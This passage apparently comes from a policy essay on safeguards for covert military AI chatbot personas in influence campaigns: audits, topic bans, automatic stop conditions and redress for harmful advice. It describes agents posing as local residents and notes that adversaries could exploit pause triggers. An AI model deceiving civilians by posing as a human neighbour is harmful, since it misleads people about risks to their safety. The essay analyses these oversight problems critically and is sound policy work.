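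An auditor would need access to those logs, staff who know the dialect, and independence from the command that runs the campaign. Section 1631 already requires the Pentagon to designate a body to measure the effects of influence work, separate from the people who do it. Any findings from that body on whether campaigns worked don't seem to be public. Audits also tend to happen late. Kahl ordered his review only after outsiders had found the accounts. Auditors could instead test an agent before launch and after every change, but commanders would resent the delay.

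Limits on topics probably offer the most protection for the money. A command could forbid its agents to discuss vaccines, medical treatment, food aid, evacuation routes or enlistment, and forbid them to pose as nurses or aid workers. But residents also choose the topic. Someone chatting about buses may ask whether the bridge is safe, and a filter that works in English may miss the question in a local dialect. A chatbot that is openly a chatbot can refuse and give the number of a person who knows, but an agent posing as a neighbour would look odd if it suddenly refused to discuss the bridge, so its operators will be tempted to loosen the rule.

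Stop conditions are supposed to catch whatever the other measures miss. The system might pause when a user mentions a child in danger, offers to inform on someone, or says that the last answer was wrong. If staff need half an hour to notice a fault and shut everything down, a network that sends 10,000 replies a day will send about 200 more in that time. Automatic pauses are quicker, but a militia that learns the triggers can use them to silence the network. Stopping can also be dangerous, because an informant waiting for instructions may take a risk if the persona goes quiet, so a human has to be ready to take over.

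The plan for correction and redress is the hardest to reconcile with secrecy. If a disclosed chatbot sends people to the wrong bridge, the army can message everyone who asked, correct the notice and pay for the damage. A covert network can send a correction as Mariam, but paying compensation would reveal that the army runs the persona. American law lets the Pentagon make voluntary payments to foreign civilians for death, injury or damage connected with its use of force. But a family that hit a militia's mine after taking a persona's advice might not qualify, and would first have to learn that the advice came from the army.
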